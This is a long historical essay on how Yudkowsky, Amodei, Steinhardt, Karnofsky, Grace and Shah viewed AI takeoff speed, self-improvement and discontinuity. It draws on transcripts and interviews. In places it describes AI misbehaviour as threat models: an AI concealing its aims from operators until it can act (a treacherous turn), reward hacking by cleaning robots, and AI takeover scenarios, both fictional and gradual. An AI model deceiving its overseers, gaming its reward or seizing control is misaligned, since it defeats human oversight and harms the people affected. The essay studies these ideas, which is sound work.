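Yudkowsky had given Ngo much the same explanation in 2021. He said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an AI to get much further once it was far enough along, never as the way it would reach human-level generality. He said Ngo was mistaking a point he had argued at length, because other people got stuck there, for the centre of his view. In a comment of 6 November, at the start of the published conversations, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise him by naming his "MAIN idea", because what he talks about depends on what each listener already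 finds obvious.

Soares describes belated articulation in Ngo's sense, which is plausible because people argue at greatest length about whatever their opponents deny. But by his own account he joined the field only in 2013 or 2014 and was not present for the debate with Hanson, so his description of that period is a reconstruction.

A commenter under the essay by Soares and Bensinger objected that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. The commenter cited the institute's website from about 2006 and the 2011 debate, in which Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The commenter concluded that self-improvement had been at least partly central to what the institute expected. The plan is good evidence for this, because an organisation would not plan to build a system just to win an argument about what AI could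 do.

In a chat with invited participants in early September 2021, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine an AI reaching human level and beyond without self-improvement or the other tricks he had once thought necessary. Very simple systems, he said, had begun to generalise, and they improved quickly with more computing power. He thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He also found it more plausible than before that AI might stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while before any intelligence explosion began.

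This fits Yudkowsky's statement to Ngo only if he had expected human insight to take AI most of the way to human level and self-improvement to take it much further. Even then, he had changed his mind about what rapid progress requires. In the discussion under his own essay, Soares similarly guessed that he, Yudkowsky or both had once conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, and he apologised for the confusion.

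The change probably came with deep learning. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, and the deep learning revolution had shifted his views a lot, and that he did not remember Christiano's arguments shifting them at all. Soares recalls that he and Yudkowsky adjusted their views in 2015 and 2016, around the time of the Go program AlphaGo. At a conference in January 2015, Soares had given deep learning something like a 10–40% chance of leading to general AI. He also concedes that people at MIRI were slow to see how far it might go.

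Yudkowsky explained his error in unusual detail. He had focused on an interesting way for AI to improve, which was also his strongest argument against Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier for the boring reason that developers could get results by using thousands of specialised chips on a problem. He blamed himself for paying too much attention to an audience that took Hanson's arguments very seriously. He thought he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". Ngo replied that such an argument becomes incorrect if it assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

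Hanson drew a different lesson from the same systems. In *Foom Update*, he noted that recent AI systems had done almost no self-improvement, and that their values remained simple and separate from the rest of the system. This counts against self-improvement as the source of the progress so far. The same systems lend some support to Yudkowsky's separate claim that capability can rise fast and generalise widely.

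### Yudkowsky's comments on "Takeoff speeds"

Yudkowsky still expected a fast takeoff. On 14 September 2021, he read Christiano's essay at Ngo's request and commented on each section as he went. The transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, which includes follow-up comments from November, contains some of his clearest statements on the subject.

Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, not to leap to 3,000% a year as in Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff. He also thought regulation would keep AI from doubling the world economy before then. AI that can build houses does not produce more houses where building them is illegal, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval causes most of the delay.

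Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come before an extremely powerful one, but he denied that it would have nearly the same impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. He also asked where one could find the company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and is now worth 10% as much.

His example of concealment goes further because the two AIs in it differ very little in ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators will do nothing suspicious, since they would catch it, but one that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, there are no warnings because the AI hides its aims while it is weak. This can happen even if its abilities improve smoothly, provided it understands its situation before it can act on it. The example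 does not show that weaker systems would be this careful. They might misjudge what they could get away with, and their failed attempts would then be the warnings Christiano expected.

Christiano argued that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, which dies out or runs away depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. A tiny, continuous change in that number can make the difference between the two. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if the average is 0.999 but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour, whereas Christiano's argument required it to last years.

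The comparison shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but not that AI research works this way. In 2022 Christiano replied that he expected the feedback to exceed the critical value well before takeoff, with humans and AIs contributing to the same research and progress accelerating over years. He expected nothing dramatic at the threshold, because the reaction would already be running slowly. He thought the evidence increasingly favoured this view, since AI systems had learned to write code in much the same way as humans and were approaching human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

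Yudkowsky also made clear that his conclusion did not depend on winning this dispute. He imagined a company using fairly crude AI on Twitter to persuade voters to accept open borders and more house building, which would double world output in four years. General AI would arrive only afterwards, making this a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yudkowsky wrote, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES". Elsewhere in the comments he sketched an AI that improves itself in secret, then complained that people treat any such example as if his whole worldview depended on it. He had offered it only to show that a step in Christiano's reasoning was invalid.

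In 2021 Yudkowsky still thought a fast takeoff was likely, but he did not think catastrophe required one. Someone who noticed only the second belief might have reported that he had abandoned the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated both beliefs in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* and call a sudden rise through recursive self-improvement "decently likely". But they write that their arguments don't require such a rise, only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. They think speed still matters because people may have very little time left if they wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything.

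The fictional disaster in the book follows the same reasoning. Its AI, Sable, decides against improving itself because it has not solved its own alignment problem and could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares delayed the intelligence explosion until after the AI controls the planet to show that the core argument works without one.

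In her review, Collier complained that the book hardly defends fast takeoff, which she called central to its claim that extinction is nearly inevitable. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, because the book claims that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. She thought that if AI progresses continuously, even fairly fast, people would have several chances to learn from failures.

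Harms answered that the number of chances does not depend on speed. He compared the problem to an asteroid that people detect too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Everything they learned from earlier spacecraft is useful, but they still get only one attempt, because failure is global and irreversible. Experience with weaker AIs may likewise help, he argued, but none of it comes from an AI that can take over the world.

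In a reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had put part of her claim in an extreme and inaccurate form. An earlier draft had distinguished between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity. She still held that the book needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and earlier systems. The book claims that current methods *will* fail, and she thought this could be plausible, but not certain, if future systems resembled present ones. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biological weapons, for instance, might require many slow experiments, and AIs could surpass human experts for a long time without being able to defeat everyone.

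Collier and another commenter disagreed about whether Sable's story contains a jump. Engineers leave the AI to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Collier read this as the sudden appearance of new abilities and desires. The other commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable probably had similar thoughts but were not smart enough to carry them out, and that the improvement came from three engineering advances of a kind that already happens between generations of AI models. Both readings may fit the story, because ordinary technical progress could look like a sudden change in the AI's behavior.

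Collier's narrower criticism is persuasive against the book's certainty. It is hard to be certain that no lesson from weaker systems will apply to dangerous ones without assuming that the two differ in some important way. But that difference could come from something other than an intelligence explosion, so her criticism does not show that the book secretly relies on one.

The book's position clarifies what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021. Soares and Bensinger had also written in 2022 that the first general AI might be able to kill everyone before it could improve itself. The book's position is partly new compared with the one Yudkowsky defended against Hanson, because he had come to believe that more computing power could do much of what he had expected self-improvement to do. He was still defending the self-improvement route in the 2013 report, and had described the route through more computing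 power by September 2021. As both men recall it, much of the change came around AlphaGo and AlphaZero, between 2015 and 2017.

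## Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt before and after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Yudkowsky and Soares dated their changes of view from memory, but for Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt there is a record from the time. On 27 October 2013 they argued with Yudkowsky about what kind of AI to prepare for, and MIRI later published the conversation. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. In June 2016 they and four co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which makes a case for safety research that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The 2013 conversation gives little sign that either man had ever relied on the intelligence explosion argument, so the paper may not mark a change of mind for them.

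### The meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, also took part. In January 2014, MIRI published a 62-page transcript with a list of disagreements (MIRI 2014). Steinhardt drafted the list, Yudkowsky rewrote his side's entries, and MIRI released it once every participant was happy with it. The participants dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the wording, and MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the published record has some of the usual limits of private documents. But the conversation took place more than five years before others noticed the shift.

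In the transcript that MIRI released, it is mostly Yudkowsky who assumes a sudden takeoff. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually enough to plot on neat charts. He did not expect people to encounter the relevant problems before a self-improving AI had gone "Foom". He also doubted that commercial AI would lead smoothly to superintelligence, because he expected a sudden jump in the sophistication of an AI's concepts. Steinhardt replied that he did not see how this bore on the question of how an AI would learn human values. He did not say how likely he thought the jump was.

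He was slightly more definite about self-improvement. He thought AI below the human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI, which counts against the feedback loop starting early but leaves open what human-level AI would do. He also said self-modification could quite possibly be the wrong way to think about AI, but immediately softened this by calling it one useful lens among others and adding that he did not feel strongly either way. Yudkowsky, who had just said his jaw would drop if anyone told him the intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about, did not object to the softer version.

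Amodei said even less about speed. He agreed that an error in the part of a system that modifies itself could distort its purpose, and he conceded that a hostile AI might win too quickly to need a deep understanding of people. Neither remark is a forecast, and he may only have been arguing on Yudkowsky's terms. Karnofsky complained at one point that the whole discussion assumed people would give an AI a goal and then let it loose on the world. Steinhardt replied that he had been trying to choose topics that did not depend on this assumption.

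The participants disagreed more openly about what the AI would be like. Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google, in perhaps 10 or 20 years, had built a vision system as good as the human visual cortex using statistical methods like those of neural networks. He doubted that an AI containing such a system would necessarily be dangerous, even though nobody could fully understand how the vision system worked. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use it in a safe AI, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and did not choose actions. He also thought that neural networks had lost out to other methods, but Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around.

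Steinhardt thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees based on past behaviour, because a system that became superintelligent would face circumstances that no test had covered. Amodei and Steinhardt also found it relatively plausible that people could build an "oracle", a system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought that a goal-free oracle might be possible, but that it would take 50 more years of work than Friendly AI, MIRI's name for a superintelligence with good values.

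The disagreement most relevant to the 2016 paper was about goals. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, then covers the universe with smiling faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They argued that an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed model of human beings, so it would be strange for it to have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. He added that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, which lead to failed predictions, but not against wrong values.

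Steinhardt accepted part of this during the meeting. He agreed that an AI cannot work out what to value from information about the world alone, and he called getting an AI to learn the right goals a pretty real problem. But he expected people to have strong incentives to solve it before anyone built superhuman AI.

### Steinhardt's advice and his 2015 essay

On 21 January 2014 Steinhardt discussed MIRI's strategy again, this time only with Muehlhauser. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of the conversation. Steinhardt said that to interest researchers in AI safety, he would point to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He said MIRI did not have to persuade anyone of its uncommon views about self-improving AI, and gave himself as an example: "I don't believe all these things, and I think the problem is really important."

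That remark is the best evidence on whether he chose this framing for its audience or believed it himself, and it supports both. He recommended the framing because it would persuade researchers, and he had himself been persuaded that the problem was important without accepting all of MIRI's views. The only view he said he rejected was the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His doubts may therefore have been about self-improvement, or mostly about something else.

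Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar appeal, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". But he thought a strongly self-improving AI would pose a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because people could not simply test it, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. If both men had published essays on trustworthy software that month, the essays might have looked much alike, but Muehlhauser's would have left out one of his main reasons for concern.

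In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay mainly for other AI researchers, Steinhardt (2015) asked whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He answered the first question with a firm yes, because machine-learning models were opaque and fragile. For example, one program for picking out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but only 58% accurate on another that looked similar.

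His answer to the second question was a tentative yes. He described several ways in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, each of which seemed to him unlikely but not implausible:

- A small group could use AI to take over huge numbers of internet-connected devices and gain a decisive military advantage in a short time.
- Terrorists or governments could use cheap autonomous weapons that are hard to detect, or such weapons could malfunction.
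- A highly capable AI could acquire a lot of power and pursue too narrow a goal.
- Rapid automation could cause mass unemployment before governments had time to respond.
- People could lose the ability to understand or correct the systems that run their governments and economies.

Recursive self-improvement is not on the list. The last danger is close to the gradual-failure argument, and Christiano may have influenced it, since Steinhardt thanked him for comments on a draft. Steinhardt also thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Soares, so the essay is not independent evidence of what people outside this circle thought.

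Steinhardt wrote that an AI would learn from experience and probably run much faster than a human brain, so its abilities might change too rapidly for the usual trial and error. Bostrom had the same worry, and Muehlhauser had raised it in January 2014. Steinhardt's version depends on fast learning but not on a feedback loop.

Steinhardt had also moved towards Yudkowsky on goals. An AI with too narrow a goal is an example of the kind of failure he had found implausible in 2013. He now conceded that it might seem implausible at first, but argued that it was possible in theory because an AI's capabilities are easier to improve than its values. An AI with false beliefs will notice that its predictions fail, he explained, but it might never get a similar sign that its values are wrong. Yudkowsky had made essentially the same argument at the meeting. If Steinhardt changed his mind between 2013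 and 2015, he moved closer to the older case for concern.

### How the paper describes accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended harm caused by flaws in an AI system's design. It set out five research problems, grouped by where the fault arises. Amodei explained the groups that August in a podcast interview with the risk researcher Seth Baum (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*).

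Two of the problems come from giving a system the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, which is a *negative side effect*. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt may disable its vision or push the mess into a closet, which is *reward hacking*. The third problem, *scalable oversight*, arises when people know the right objective but cannot practically check often whether the system is meeting it. A robot that asked its owner about every object before throwing it away would be little help, so it has to learn from a few answers what the owner wants to keep.

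The other two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* means keeping a system that does not yet understand its surroundings from doing damage while it tries things out, as a child might by pressing a button on a stove. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. Amodei had seen speech recognisers trained on unaccented American speech without background noise do terribly with accents or noise.

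These problems can all occur in systems that never improve themselves. In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. They did not claim that the scenarios were impossible, or even improbable. They also expected the five problems to become more important as AI advanced.

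Olah made the same point more bluntly in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog. He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground people's concerns in real machine-learning research. He was criticizing how people had argued, and someone who expected an intelligence explosion could have agreed.

At least one of the paper's authors, Christiano, probably expected an intelligence explosion, since he predicted something like one in essays from 2014 and 2018. Unless he abandoned this view and returned to it within those four years, he signed a paper that left out something he believed. Five months after the paper appeared, he published "Prosaic AI alignment" under his own name. The paper had six authors, so its omission of an intelligence explosion does not show what any one of them thought about it.

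### Reasons, audience and method

Amodei and Steinhardt certainly wrote *Concrete Problems* with an audience in mind. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky had said MIRI would have to do 50% or even 80% of the work on a problem before it could hand the rest to academics. Amodei thought this was the wrong thing to attempt. He thought MIRI only needed to explain in ordinary English what the problem was and why people should care, and academics were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky said this sounded possible, but he did not expect Amodei to be right. *Concrete Problems* does roughly what Amodei had recommended.

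Amodei's interview with Baum nevertheless suggests that the framing was more than a way to win over sceptical colleagues. He said his interest in safety began with the brittleness of the systems he had worked on at Baidu and Google. He also mentioned the Google image classifier that had labelled photographs of people of colour as gorillas. Reinforcement learning then made him more worried, because it can put a machine in direct control of physical things. He thought the stakes would rise as systems became more powerful, and said they were advancing very quickly.

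Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But in Conn's transcript, he said it was very important for researchers, for now, to "stick to the kind of scenarios that have been built today", which would leave them better equipped if the more distant scenarios arose. This reason for the framing was about how he thought research makes progress, rather than about persuasion or which danger is greatest. Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser something similar in 2014, when he said he would choose the same problems whether human-level AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away, because he could already see the next fundamental difficulties and wanted to work on those. A researcher who thinks this way can write about cleaning robots while still undecided about superintelligence.

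The interview is weaker evidence about when Amodei became interested. He gave it in public, soon after the paper came out, to promote the same way of thinking about safety. In it he also traced his interest to his work in the AI industry, but in October 2013, when he was still a biophysicist, he had already reread Karnofsky's posts about MIRI and spent hours debating the subject. Both accounts can be right, because he may have found the arguments interesting without wanting to work on them. At the meeting he had pointed out that the debate was partly about the value of Friendly AI as a separate field.

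His 2016 examples also need not conflict with his earlier scepticism about the AI that produces smiling faces, even though a robot that closes its eyes is pursuing a crude goal too. In 2013 he was objecting to the idea of a very capable AI with such a goal. In 2016 he attributed literal-mindedness to the systems of the day and hoped that people would someday build ones with more common sense, so he could have held both opinions throughout.

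The private conversation of 2014 comes close to settling the question for Steinhardt, because he described the framing as sufficient for himself as well as for others. Amodei's reasons appear to have been similar, but the evidence is a public interview in which he explained his motives without estimating how likely an intelligence explosion was. Both men fit Ngo's idea of a change of membership better than a change of mind. They had also heard the older argument from Yudkowsky himself, so their doubts count for more than those of newcomers who never examined it. But the doubts they expressed at the meeting were mainly about goals, oracles and statistical methods, and only slightly about takeoff.

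### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky did change his mind, and said so. In May 2012 he published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a long criticism of MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. One of his main objections was that it had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, and a tool, which only displays them. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

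Karnofsky was still defending this idea at the meeting in October 2013. He denied thinking that Friendly AI would be easy. He thought it was so hard that people should wait for better AI tools to help them, and he expected many opportunities for testing along the way. Yudkowsky replied that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them. Karnofsky's plan required a long enough interval between helpful AI and dangerous AI, so they disagreed partly about how fast takeoff would be.

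They met again on 16 January 2014. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that they did "not see eye to eye on AI", and he thought this might explain their whole disagreement about priorities. But he already saw existential risks in general as a great opportunity for donors, with far too little funding, and was open to putting some resources into them.

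In September 2016 Holden Karnofsky published "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", one of which was the importance of risks from advanced AI. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that one might be the difference between tools and agents. He changed his mind as he got to know the field and saw how its members responded to *Superintelligence*.

In his case, there is an earlier and a later statement on the same subject, with an explanation of what happened in between. The 2014 conversation also shows that he already took existential risks seriously while he still disagreed with MIRI about AI. He later became more concerned about AI, which is the opposite of the change people suspected in 2019, and this does not imply that he had either accepted or rejected the intelligence explosion. Amodei and Steinhardt left no comparable pair of statements,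 because neither of them accepts the intelligence-explosion argument in any early text.

### Amodei in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress.

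The 2026 statement doesn't show what Amodei thought about recursive self-improvement when *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016, because it is about what AI companies were doing in 2026. He may have expected it all along and kept quiet so that machine-learning researchers would take him seriously, or he may have dismissed it and later changed his mind. In either case, or if he had never formed an opinion, he would have reported it once it seemed to have begun.

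He also had ten more years of evidence by then, including what he could see inside his own company, and he was writing about policy instead of introducing a list of research problems. The statement doesn't commit him to a discontinuity, even in 2026. Only something he wrote or said around 2016 could show what he expected then. The closest he comes in the 2013 transcript is agreeing that a mistake during self-modification would be dangerous, and he could have agreed with that while thinking no AI would ever modify itself.

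## Katja Grace, Rohin Shah and Lawrence Chan on their own views

Katja Grace, unlike Amodei, left an early record of her views. In 2019 Adamczewski named her and Christiano as people who had dropped the assumption of a discontinuity, but she had argued against one on her blog years before *Superintelligence* came out. Her post *How far can AI jump*, probably from 2009, explained why she didn't expect a single self-improving AI to take over the world. She wrote it just after attending the Singularity Summit, a conference the Singularity Institute last held in 2012, so it is older than Christiano's 2014 essays even if the 2009 date is wrong.

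Grace thought more intelligent creatures would probably be better at improving their own intelligence. People already use their concepts and tools to make better ones, and she saw no fundamental difference when an AI adjusts its own design. But she doubted that the effect would be big enough for one machine to leave the rest of the economy behind permanently. That would take either one big jump or slightly faster growth over a very long time. Nobody keeps growing faster for that long by chance, so this would also take a big jump, in the form of an innovation that nobody else came close to matching.

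No human invention had put one group that far ahead. Humans did overtake other species, but species share far less useful information with one another than people do. Grace imagined someone inventing writing and keeping it secret. That person would accumulate far less recorded knowledge than someone who shared the system and could read what others wrote. A secretive AI project would have the same problem, because much of the improvement in software comes from people using it.

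She also answered two arguments for a jump. The first was that human-level AI would be far beyond existing technology, and she replied that people might still get there gradually. The second was that an AI might be able to improve itself indefinitely. She replied that AIs with less ability to improve themselves would probably come first, so the whole field would already be moving fast. In 2018, Christiano gave almost the same reply to the argument from recursive self-improvement. Grace conceded that an AI could probably stop its rivals if it took only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world together, but she had heard no good evidence that such fast growth was likely.

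Grace therefore accepted the intelligence explosion in its literal sense but rejected the discontinuity. In her companion post, *Why will we be extra wrong about AI values*, she argued that the danger of bad values depends on a big jump, because a researcher who suddenly discovered a fundamental equation of intelligence would have no idea what it would do. If progress was incremental, she saw little reason to expect particularly bad values, even in AI that became a powerful influence on society. She later abandoned this conclusion.

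### A sceptic at MIRI

Grace later worked at MIRI as a junior employee and helped edit Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". She mentioned this to Filan in the 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, and added that she no longer remembered the report well. Her early posts make it unlikely that she was an insider who had lost faith in the argument, as the interview alone might suggest. She could have been persuaded for a while in between, but her known writings from 2014 and 2015 do not suggest it.

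Most of the material from her reading group on *Superintelligence* cannot settle the question, since she was explaining someone else's book. In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the post for its first section, she told readers that her own thoughts were in the comments. But her remark that AI systems could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage fits the earlier posts. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, from January 2015, while the group was still running, Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's. She wrote that a common argument from brain size for "not long at all" did not work in any straightforward way.

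### Looking for jumps in other technologies

At AI Impacts, which she runs, Grace looked for historical evidence on the same question. The group measured a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, a technology made in a single jump. She told Filan that across 38 trends they had found ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress.

Some famous inventions were less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only a moderate discontinuity, and American cotton production was already rising rapidly before it. Penicillin did not cause a jump in any of the syphilis trends the group could find, because the treatment just before it was already much better than mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

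Ten in 38 is about 26%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often technologies jump. The group found its cases by asking people to suggest them, and some of the trends measured the same technology in different ways. Records from just before a supposed jump are also often missing, which makes the jump hard to confirm.

Someone worried about AI also needs to know the chance of a jump at around the human level, which Grace thought was much lower than the chance of a jump at some point. If a technology had a 26% chance of a jump somewhere in ten equally risky stages (ten is an invented number), the chance at any one stage would be only about 3%. A good argument about AI in particular could still outweigh such a low starting point, and in 2018 AI Impacts published a page collecting the arguments people had made. Filan read the page as expressing scepticism about a fast takeoff. Grace agreed,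 though she thought some of the arguments might become good ones with further support.

The group also studied how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. Filan cited 38 years for draughts, about 30 each for chess and Go, and 21 for the video game StarCraft. Recognising images took only about three years. The tentative estimate for measuring time was 3,000 years, ending with the pendulum clocks of the 1660s.

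Grace was puzzled that people still described AI as passing quickly from below human level to above it. Filan found the figures surprising, since humans seem much more similar to one another than to other animals. Grace replied that wheelbarrows of the same design can also differ enormously in how well they work if they are broken in different ways. The figures count against a general rule that AI crosses the human range quickly, but they cover only narrow tasks, so they don't show how long a system with general abilities would take.

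None of this led Grace to reject the intelligence explosion. In 2021 she said that the world was "already in an intelligence explosion that's quite slow moving", and thought that ordinary feedback in technology might eventually become extremely fast. She distinguished progress before AI can help much with AI research from progress after. In her view, a strong explosion would be so unusual that the history of technologies like the cotton gin could not rule it out. But for one to appear out of nowhere, AI would first have to jump from helping little with research to helping a lot, and history is relevant to how likely that jump is.

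### Where Grace did change her mind

By 2021 Grace no longer thought the danger of bad values depended on a sudden jump in capability. When Filan asked for the basic case that AI might be catastrophic, she gave two routes. An AI might become very capable very fast and take over, or humans might lose control of the future over a longer period, perhaps through economic competition. She imagined AIs that obey the law and trade with people, who end up slightly richer. If the AIs then take over the universe for purposes that people do not value, humanity survives but loses nearly everything the future could have offered.

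This is a version of the gradual-failure argument, and it conflicts with the early companion post. Grace therefore changed her mind about whether a slow takeoff is dangerous, not about whether takeoff will be slow, and she became more concerned. The change must have happened before Adamczewski wrote about her in early 2019, but her early posts and the interview don't show exactly when.

Grace had reservations about the slow route. It assumes that more capable actors gather more resources, and she pointed out that the smartest people do not end up with everything. They also need good connections, luck and the trust of others, who may try to stop someone they distrust. Filan thought a better comparison was people and dogs, which are easy to trick. Grace granted that enough intelligence might win on its own, but found this less clear than people often assume. She published a fuller set of counterarguments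 in 2022.

Grace did connect one increase in her concern with a particular finding. In a 2016 survey that she led, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. She told Filan that this was more support for trying to steer AI than she thought she had expected. The result can't explain why she began to worry about gradual failure in particular, because the survey question was about how bad the outcome would be, not how it would come about.

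Filan also asked why nobody seemed to have answered AI Impacts' page on fast progress, although many people still expected fast progress. Grace knew of no reply. She guessed that some readers had changed their minds somewhat, but that people probably do not change their minds much overall. This is only an impression, but Grace had spent years trying to change minds on this subject and might have been expected to overestimate her success.

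### What motivated Shah

Rohin Shah arrived later. In October 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) described him as a fifth-year PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so he probably started graduate school in 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* came out.

Earlier in 2019, in a comment on Adamczewski's essay that he had drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah said he was most motivated by the argument that AI would have a very large impact and that it was worth some effort to make that impact positive. This is the broadest of the six arguments on Ngo's list, and accepting it doesn't require any particular view of takeoff.

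In the same comment, Shah called misalignment without a discontinuity a particularly important case. He expected people to deal with it if it arose, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity. He admitted there was no good detailed account of why the problem would not occur or how people would fix it, and he wanted one.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* on 6 August 2019, Shah argued that if AI develops gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in ways that cause extinction, and researchers will learn from the small failures. As an example, he said that researchers did a lot of work on fairness after people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He knew that others expected developers to patch the visible fault and carry on, and he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his.

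Shah guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who work on safety for the sake of the long-term future did nothing more. The figure excludes misuse and other dangers, and he gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. He worried that it was too confident, and at one point said 80 to 90%.

Gradual takeoff was the most important reason for this optimism. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70% if the best AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he had even less faith in this number than in the others. A jump with probability *p* adds 0.7*p* to the total risk, so he can have thought such a jump at most about 14% likely if the total is 10%, or about 29% likely if the total is 20%. He gave no probability for the jump, but said slow takeoff was much more likely than fast takeoff.

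Shah's estimate of the danger therefore depended heavily on takeoff, though his stated reason for working on it hardly did. If he had become convinced that a jump was coming, he would have thought the risk much higher, but his motive could have stayed the same. Readers couldn't tell from his motive alone whether he expected an intelligence explosion.

He had other disagreements with MIRI. He did not think every sufficiently powerful AI would act as if it were maximising some quantity, and he expected a learned system to be a mixture of rules of thumb, without a separate goal that one could replace. He also doubted that intelligence has a single ideal form that somebody could write as a program. These views put him much closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky in their old debate.

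Shah rejected the jump but did not make gradual failure central to his thinking. He told AI Impacts that he kept forgetting the scenario in which AIs slowly replace humans and humans lose control of the future, though it still seemed "totally possible" to him. Like Christiano, he expected a slow takeoff, but he found the prospect mostly reassuring, while Christiano had taken it as a warning.

### The AI Impacts interviews as evidence

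In August and September 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Shah, Christiano, Hanson and Adam Gleave, who like Shah was a PhD student at the Berkeley centre. Shah summarised the four interviews in his newsletter. All four interviewees doubted that there would be a discontinuity, but this does not show that all four had changed their minds, since Hanson was one of Yudkowsky's longest-standing opponents.

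At the start of her conversation with Shah, Asya Bergal said that the interviewers were particularly interested in arguments for scepticism, or for thinking that AI would be safe by default. Shah replied that he partially endorsed those arguments. Bergal later called his 90% unusually high. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* pointed out that this was a separate claim about how he compared with other people, presumably those who work on AI safety full-time, and the four interviews can't provide that comparison.

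The transcripts are more candid than most public interviews in one respect, because the interviewees spoke as if in private. AI Impacts explained in the same discussion that it had not planned to publish the conversations when it held them, so it was giving the interviewees a chance to edit the transcripts. They could remove anything they regretted, but Shah left in his doubts about his own figures, which is a reason to think that he did not change the substance.

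The interviewees thought safety work was worthwhile even though they were optimistic about the outcome. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from 27 August, Gleave said AI researchers did not seem to be paying enough attention to building safe and reliable systems. He also thought several unsolved technical problems could plausibly appear without much advance notice. That can happen even if capabilities grow smoothly, so this reason for safety work does not depend on a discontinuity either.

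### Newcomer or convert

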